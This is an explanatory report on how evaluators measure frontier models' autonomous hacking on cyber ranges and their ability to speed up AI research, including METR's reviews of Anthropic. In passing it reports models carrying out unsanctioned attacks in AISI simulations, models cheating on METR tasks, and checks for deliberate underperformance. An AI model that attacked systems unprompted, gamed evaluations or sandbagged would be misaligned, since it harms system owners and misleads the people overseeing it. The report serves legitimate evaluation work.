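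By July, four publicly released models with private weights had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 did much worse, completing it once in 10 attempts and averaging 17 steps, but this was only three months after the first completion by any model. Moonshot was about to let anyone download K3's weights, and K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting any of the attacks in the evaluation.

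The average number of steps is a limited measure of capability. K3's average was only one step higher than Opus 4.6's, although K3 finished once and Opus 4.6 never did. AISI also points out that the averages don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

Irregular's nearest equivalent is CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 long scenarios in which a model has to plan an attack, adapt, and recover from its failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once.

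### What ten attempts can show

The newer Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10, but ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer one was twice as good. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the older version and from about 26% to 88% for the newer one. A model with a true rate of 45% could easily have produced either result.

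Comparing the two checkpoints directly leads to the same conclusion. If they were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in 20 total attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. An evaluator would need about 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. AISI did have other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because it also completed Cooling Tower, where the older one had failed.

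A low success rate offers limited reassurance, because an attacker can try again. Assume that attempts are independent. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, the chance that five all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is 83%. At a 10% success rate, which is Kimi K3's result taken at face value, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 41%, and it takes 17 attempts to reach 83%.

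These figures are uncertain because the sample is small. If the true success rate behind a result of 3 in 10 is 7%, five attempts give the attacker only about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once, but if it is 65%, success is almost certain. Assuming that attempts are independent also favours the attacker, because a model may fail repeatedly for the same reason. On a real network, a failed attempt may also alert someone who then closes the way in, a risk the ranges do not include.

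### Cost per success

For an attacker who can retry, the useful measure is the cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token range attempt at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. A hypothetical model that costs $85 an attempt and succeeds 30% of the time would cost about $283 per success, or $14 for each of the 20 hours a human expert would need. A model that costs $1.19 an attempt could match that price with a success rate of 0.4%, but it would probably fail every attempt in a ten-attempt test and so appear harmless.

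This doesn't mean V4-Pro is as dangerous as a stronger model. It didn't get as far through The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and if its true success rate is zero, no number of cheap attempts will help. But ten failures aren't enough to distinguish a rate of zero from a small one that would make repeated attempts worth paying for.

Models with equal success rates can differ greatly in cost. On short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, so real costs may vary. A criminal group that attacks thousands of companies and needs only a few attacks to succeed would care much more about that 45-fold difference than about a few points on a benchmark. Success on the first attempt matters more to someone attacking one well-monitored target, where a failure could end the operation.

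### Zero Energy

By April 2026 AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated protection software on individual computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI gives the model only an objective and network access, with no login for the company's systems. To succeed, the model has to obtain a credential that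 gives administrative control over the research section, and there is no planted route to it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished; an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The small samples matter much less here, because the 95% interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts starts at about 74%.

Both Astra models had a 100% success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 60% less. Headlines about a network compromised in five hours refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which cost about $50.

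AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI also reported that both Astra models did original security research during the test, forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments and building their own tools. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

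A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI had intended, because it let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge. The models were roughly in the position of an attacker who had already got inside but had no passwords. Vishal Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will strengthen the isolation in the next version and test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Until then, Zero Energy is good evidence about what these models can do once inside a network, but weaker evidence that they can get in.

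AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network, whereas Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both statements may be right, because Irregular tested individual products and AISI tested a whole network, where a weakness in how the parts fit together can be enough for an attack to succeed. But OpenAI's definition of Critical hacking ability depends on the word "hardened", and these two uses of the word point to different answers about whether GPT-6 Astra meets that definition.

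### What the ranges leave out

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy includes a human defender, which is their most important omission. Real companies often have staff who investigate alerts, cut off infected machines and cancel stolen logins. The Last Ones also has no defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection software, but no AI system that responds to an attack.

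A noisy attack might therefore succeed in a cyber range and fail against a real company. Only Irregular's evasion exercises bear directly on this here. GPT-6 Astra did no better on them than its predecessor, though it improved almost everywhere else. This is a small set of exercises, but it is a reason not to assume that the ability to avoid detection has improved as much as the ability to break in.

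Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly said the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

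Haigh's two views are consistent because many companies have weaker security than the simulated one. Zero Energy has no forgotten old systems or real users who make mistakes, both of which give an attacker more opportunities. It is harder to assess the effect of the network's small size and its lack of cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. AISI also had to turn off one Windows security feature that did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates.

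AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy partly meets that aim. Evaluators can also make a test more realistic by using real systems, as Irregular does with commercial products and AISI did with its own cloud, or by giving the model what an attacker would have. AISI has run some ranges with internet access so that models could find their own tools. OpenAI explained this after the arrangement led to an incident outside the test. AISI kept internet access off for Zero Energy.

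More realistic ranges still wouldn't measure how much a model helps a human attacker, which is what many developers' thresholds concern. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that evaluators should name a particular attacker, ask what that attacker can already do, and measure what the model adds. For hacking, this would mean giving the same target to groups of people with and without the model. AISI did not do this with Zero Energy, and Help Net Security noted that a human steering the model could improve on its results. The ranges also provide little evidence of whether a model would attack something unprompted. AISI studies that in separate simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

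### The difficulty of building harder tests

Testers were already struggling to keep up when several of them spoke to Axios in July 2026 for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. EquiStamp, an evaluation company run by Chris Canal, had been asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about zero-days on the market for such flaws. A single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

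At those prices, the vulnerabilities for a benchmark with as many tasks as ExploitBench would cost between $2 million and $4 million. They would also lose their value as a test once the makers had fixed the flaws and published the details, because later models might learn about them in training. One AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities on its own. That would avoid the expense, but the model would be searching systems that belong to other people.

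Irregular's FrontierCyber avoids buying flaws by giving models real products with no known flaws. However, failures are ambiguous, and Irregular has to tell the maker about every zero-day that a model finds. AISI's ranges don't need unpublished flaws either, but Zero Energy took five months to build and lasted for one round of tests. If models keep improving at the pace of 2026, an evaluator has to start on the next range before knowing whether the current one is hard enough.

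Another weakness of public benchmarks is that developers may train on them. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, told Axios that this may be happening if every model scores 95% on a benchmark. Cisco had just built a private benchmark for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them. A private benchmark is less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders have to take more of the result on trust.

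Larger tests also use more computing power. Evaluators often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Some testers said they now got days with a model before its release, instead of weeks. For example, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November. A median attempt by GPT-6 Astra would have taken almost half of those four days.

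## How do outsiders test whether a model can do AI research?

AI research involves several different jobs, so evaluators test them separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment is largely software engineering, because it involves writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Running one can be as simple as starting a program, or as hard as spreading a training run over many machines and watching for signs of failure.

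Some of these jobs are much easier to test than others. If a model has to make a program faster, a script can time the result. Reproducing a published paper is also fairly easy to check, because the evaluator already knows what the answer should look like. This tests engineering, experiments and analysis together, but not the choice of question, which is already made. To test whether a model chooses good questions, somebody has to judge its choices, and it may take months of research to find out whether the judgement was right.

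Chan and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering. They do cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes beating human experts. But choosing between two given ideas is only a small part of deciding what to study.

The table gives the main suites of research tasks, several of them from a survey by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

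| Suite | What the model has to do | Main ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST (METR) | Complete up to 189 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning | Software engineering |
| RE-Bench (METR) | Solve seven machine-learning engineering problems, for comparison with human experts under time limits | Engineering and running experiments |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle | Engineering and running experiments |
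| PostTrainBench | Improve small language models through further training, within a fixed time | Running experiments |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce published computational studies from their code and data | Reproducing papers |
| PaperBench | Replicate AI research papers | Reproducing papers |
| MLS-Bench | Devise and build better machine-learning methods, changing only a small part of the code | Developing methods for a set problem |

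Models now do well at much of this. Kirgis and colleagues report that models reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago, and other groups have reported that agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. Progress is uneven, though. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models.

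Scores also depend on how much help the agent gets. According to a note beside GPT-5.5's results on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, someone prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped early. That is a reasonable way to draw out what the model can do, but the score then measures its performance with a person there to keep it working.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR combines RE-Bench, HCAST and a set of shorter software tasks into a single figure, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model.

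METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

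METR then runs the model six times on each task, looks for cheating, and changes successes that the model obtained by cheating to failures. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of the length. Going from one hour to two therefore reduces the model's odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve can be written as:

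p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction in brackets is 1 and p is one half. At 80% success, (t / h)^b must equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the 50% point were exactly 16 hours and the 80% point 3 hours 6 minutes, the longer time would be 5.16 times the shorter one, and b would be ln 4 / ln 5.16, or about 0.845. For a task that takes a human 40 hours, (40 / 16)^0.845 is about 2.17, so the predicted chance of success would be 1 / (1 + 2.17), or about 32%. Because 16 hours is a lower bound, this calculation illustrates the method and isn't an estimate of what Mythos Preview can do.

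The curve falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. A model with these two points would fail a fifth of three-hour tasks but still complete almost a third of week-long ones. If the same curve held at very high success rates, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

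### What a horizon leaves out

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the model does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires, like new hires or freelancers, lack the background that an existing employee would bring to each task.

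The tasks are tidier than most research. Witkin's main complaint in *Against the METR graph* is that they are contrived, and he cites METR's own list of ways in which they differ from real work. A computer can mark every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalise a mistake. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

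A steady rise in a model's time horizon (the length of task it can complete at a given success rate) on the same kind of task is informative about the pace of progress, even if the number of hours doesn't carry over to office work. There is evidence that it doesn't. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on the company's own research work and finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could do at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The comparison is imperfect, since researchers may give harder tasks to better agents, but it is still a good reason not to translate a horizon directly into staff time saved.

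### From a time horizon to a risk conclusion

In 2025 METR used time horizons to judge whether OpenAI's models were close to automating AI research. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR concluded that further incremental development was very unlikely to reach that point unless the trend broke sharply. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* adds that a review of the model's reasoning by an AI found many cases of cheating, but helped persuade METR that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

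METR then assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, for two dangers: AI that made researchers more than ten times as fast (or otherwise set off very rapid progress), and AI that could survive and acquire resources outside human control. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither change would have altered METR's conclusion that the model was a low-risk incremental improvement.

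To judge what OpenAI might build next, METR projected the model's horizon forward. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours.

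METR then asked what a model with a 20-hour horizon could do. Such a model would still fail at least half the time on longer tasks, such as rebuilding a video game after playing it. METR expected its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, to be about a quarter as long, or around five hours. Researchers working ten times as fast would have only a tenth of their former time for everything, including checking the AI's work. METR thought that reviewing and correcting code in detail would alone take longer than that, at least in some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would need an AI that could work almost unsupervised, and this model would fail too often for that.

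METR also relied on experience that agents do better on benchmarks than in messy real settings, so it could treat the time horizon as a rough upper bound on real ability. If Witkin and Naam are right that horizons overstate what models can do at work, their criticism strengthens METR's low-risk conclusion. It would also weaken any argument that a long horizon proves danger.

Some of the other premises came from OpenAI. For example, the company assured METR that it had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model and had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance. METR did not independently verify these assurances, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report.

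The projection has not been an especially good guide to the field. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. In May, METR added a figure of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. These results do not refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models and used an older set of tasks, but its worst case for OpenAI was close to what Anthropic had reached by then.

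### Why the suite ran out of hard tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that would take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five would take 16 hours or longer. The best models now complete most of the suite, so METR has the same problem AISI had with its hacking horizon.

Few long tasks are left for a model to fail, so one unexpected result can move the curve a long way. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote that when his colleagues call the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it". The human baseline is also weak here, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26.

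METR had some warning from its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. That horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. No real agent came near it at the time, because the imaginary agent's score combined the luckiest result on every task, but real models reached the same range within months.

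Changing the tasks also changes the measured trend. Since 2024, horizons had doubled every 109 days on the old suite and every 89 days on the new one. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A comparison between two models is therefore much more reliable if METR tested both on the same version of the suite. By June, METR faced cheating as well as a shortage of long tasks, and the cheating made its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol very uncertain.

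On 20 November METR published a successor in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand but fit METR's earlier trend.

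Models did much worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR specialises in designing evaluations, so its staff are well placed to recognise a useful one. Their standards may be high or idiosyncratic, but it is striking that none of the designs met them.

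### The cost of an improvement

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to give models a task that nobody can finish. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Starting in May 2024, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to compare the cost of progress by people and by AI.

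METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls the estimate very uncertain, partly because the contestants had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

Six AI models then tried to improve on a recent, highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 per run to cover computing and the cost of the model. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise. At METR's estimated price for human work, $10,000 would buy a speed improvement of about 4%.

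METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget below which an AI achieves more improvement than a human for the same money and above which it achieves less. The estimates for the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The horizon is more useful than a pass or fail mark for judging self-improvement, because an agent that finds gains only at ten times the human cost will not speed up research much.

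The speedrun is only one contest, and the models started after the easy gains had been made. The contest's maintainer thought the project could in principle adopt about 70% of the AI-generated ideas, though many were not very original. Newer models may do better. But the goal was fixed and success was measured by time, so the contest did not test whether models can decide what is worth trying to improve, which is also part of research.

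### Agents with real research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly in July 2026. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not find the answers online. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

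The team could have sent the agents' papers to ordinary peer reviewers, as some developers of automated research systems have done, but acceptance would have been an unreliable measure of their quality. NeurIPS has twice given the same submissions to two separate committees, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

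One question was whether researchers could break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data has changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credits for computing, and web access. The authors helped set the computing budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches.

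The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to their own early approaches, but gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets, discarded them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called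 this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer set up for the experiment never recommended acceptance and warned them of many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again.

Most of these failures would not have shown up in a task suite, because its designers choose the goal, the data and the measure of success in advance. Here the agents had to decide whether their data was good enough, whether a failed experiment had ruled out an idea, and when to abandon an approach. A model could make all three decisions badly and still do very well on RE-Bench.

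Two papers are a very small sample. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent would produce a paper deserving at least a weak acceptance. At that rate, both papers would fall short about half the time. The detailed record of how the agents failed is better evidence than the two rejections. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. The core team disclosed that some of its members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

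A poor harness is a less convincing explanation. The team repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and saw many of the same problems. That agent found a real dataset, but it used up its $3,000 in little more than two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. In METR's November results, models also did badly on judgement tasks, so the weakness is less likely to be peculiar to these agents.

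It is unclear how much this weakness matters for self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading AI companies comes from open-ended research and how much from steady work on well-defined targets. If most of it comes from the second kind of work, agents that can do the engineering may already speed it up considerably, even though they can't write a good paper. Settling this requires evidence from inside the companies, such as the evidence METR gathered during the 11-week study of Anthropic described in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

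## How can outsiders judge whether AI is speeding up research inside a company?

The best evidence about the pace of a company's research is private, including the scores of unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing records and researchers' views. Outsiders can check the company's argument based on this evidence, or ask to see the evidence itself. METR did both at Anthropic in 2026. In the spring it reviewed Anthropic's written case that its models could not yet automate research. Between August and October its staff examined internal data to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models.

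### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It focused on AI research, the field it knows best and treats as an early indicator for the others. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, it was not close to automating AI research, so the risk was low.

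Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be conclusive, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes flaws in the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

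Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

METR thought the survey could not support such a strong conclusion. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at one in a thousand would have had to tick the same box. Anthropic told staff in the survey's opening lines that it would use the survey to rule a higher safety level in or out, and one heading was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR suspected that this wording encouraged low answers. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the results towards lower risk, although METR saw no sign that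 the company had put strong pressure on anyone. METR was also sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own randomised trials with software developers.

Anthropic had also miscounted. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The other 15 employees surveyed put the chance below 50%, some of them after changing their minds.

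### METR's grades

METR published its review in May. For each main claim, it graded the reasoning and the presentation of the evidence, then stated whether it agreed. A "significant issue" introduces meaningful doubt about a claim without changing the overall conclusion, while a "critical issue" would have made METR disagree with the conclusion. METR recorded no critical issues. It expected Anthropic to correct some errors, so it wrote two versions of the review, and these grades come from the version that assumes the corrections.

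| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Presentation of evidence | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
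| The risk would also be very low if every AI developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Agrees |
| Anthropic will need to write fuller Risk Reports if it becomes less confident that Opus 4.6 lacks this ability | Sufficient | Not graded | Agrees |

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's Risk Report, but largely for reasons that Anthropic had not given. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also shared private material, including an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

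So the reassurance came partly from the fact that the company had already released the model. That kind of evidence doesn't exist for a model that a company uses only internally, and faster research would begin with internal use. METR's review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

### Acceleration without full automation

Anthropic had tried to rule out a model that could do all of AI research. METR's most important objection, which did not concern the survey, was that progress could speed up dramatically well before that point. METR's example is an AI that writes the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the overall direction. Suppose choosing the direction takes a tenth of the total time and AI makes everything else almost instantaneous. Research would then run nearly ten times as fast without being fully automated.

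METR also asked Anthropic to argue explicitly for using AI research as an early indicator, preferably with evidence comparing models with human experts in several fields. Models might automate another dangerous field first, in which case their failure at AI research would be falsely reassuring. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to use this indicator, but did not investigate deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as hacking and biological weapons.

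These criticisms led to only small corrections. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and both versions of the review on 27 April. METR expected Anthropic to disclose that one employee never directly answered the question, and to describe the improvements in tools as "modest", as the survey had. In return, METR dropped one significant and one minor issue. Its objections to the survey's design and to the main argument remained. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, although it could have vetoed publication during this pilot.

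### What METR would measure instead

METR recommended that future surveys have more respondents, neutral wording, and an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also asked for evidence that doesn't depend on opinion and might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency (how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing power) or spending on research inputs.

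In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed similar measures, including the capital share of AI research spending, which is the portion spent on things like computing rather than on people. A rising share could be a sign that AI is taking over the work of staff. They also wanted to know whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people's ability to oversee the research can keep pace.

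By October METR had turned its ideas into a general proposal that developers help it produce public evidence on three parts of the risk of losing control of AI: what a developer's internal incidents show about its models' alignment, whether its internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up capability growth inside the company. To judge acceleration, an assessor has to establish whether progress has sped up, how much of the change is due to AI, and whether anything is likely to prevent further acceleration.

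Whether a company's progress is accelerating is a separate question from how much AI contributes to it. Progress could accelerate because the company hired more people or bought more computers. AI could also be contributing a lot while progress stayed at the same pace, if each further improvement had become harder to find.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined these questions at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

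In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the information it had access to. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models and historical data on algorithmic efficiency. It also had figures for training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount, spending on AI agents and how much code staff produced. It could read internal surveys and analyses, and documents about research that AI systems had contributed on their own. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

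This access went far beyond a survey of 16 people, but it had limits. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. METR also relied on two Anthropic researchers who, it believed, knew more about measuring the speed-up than anyone else at the company. They met METR's team frequently, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the results. An outside team could hardly have understood the data in 11 weeks without this help, but relying on it meant that Anthropic's own experts influenced how METR saw the evidence.

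METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Most METR staff on the project held this view, but METR acknowledged substantial disagreement within the team. METR had previously thought a clear acceleration unlikely because improvements get harder to find and past progress had depended on ever more computing power. Going faster would therefore probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

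### A steeper line on Anthropic's index

The main public evidence for the estimate is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of the case for a speed-up depends on models that the public has never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three internal models, one that finished training in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

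Mowshowitz argues that the scores of these three internal models make it no longer credible that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise carried on at the same rate. Someone who looked only at released models could still say so. Three models are not many, but they cover exactly the months in dispute, and outsiders could not have had their scores without Anthropic's cooperation.

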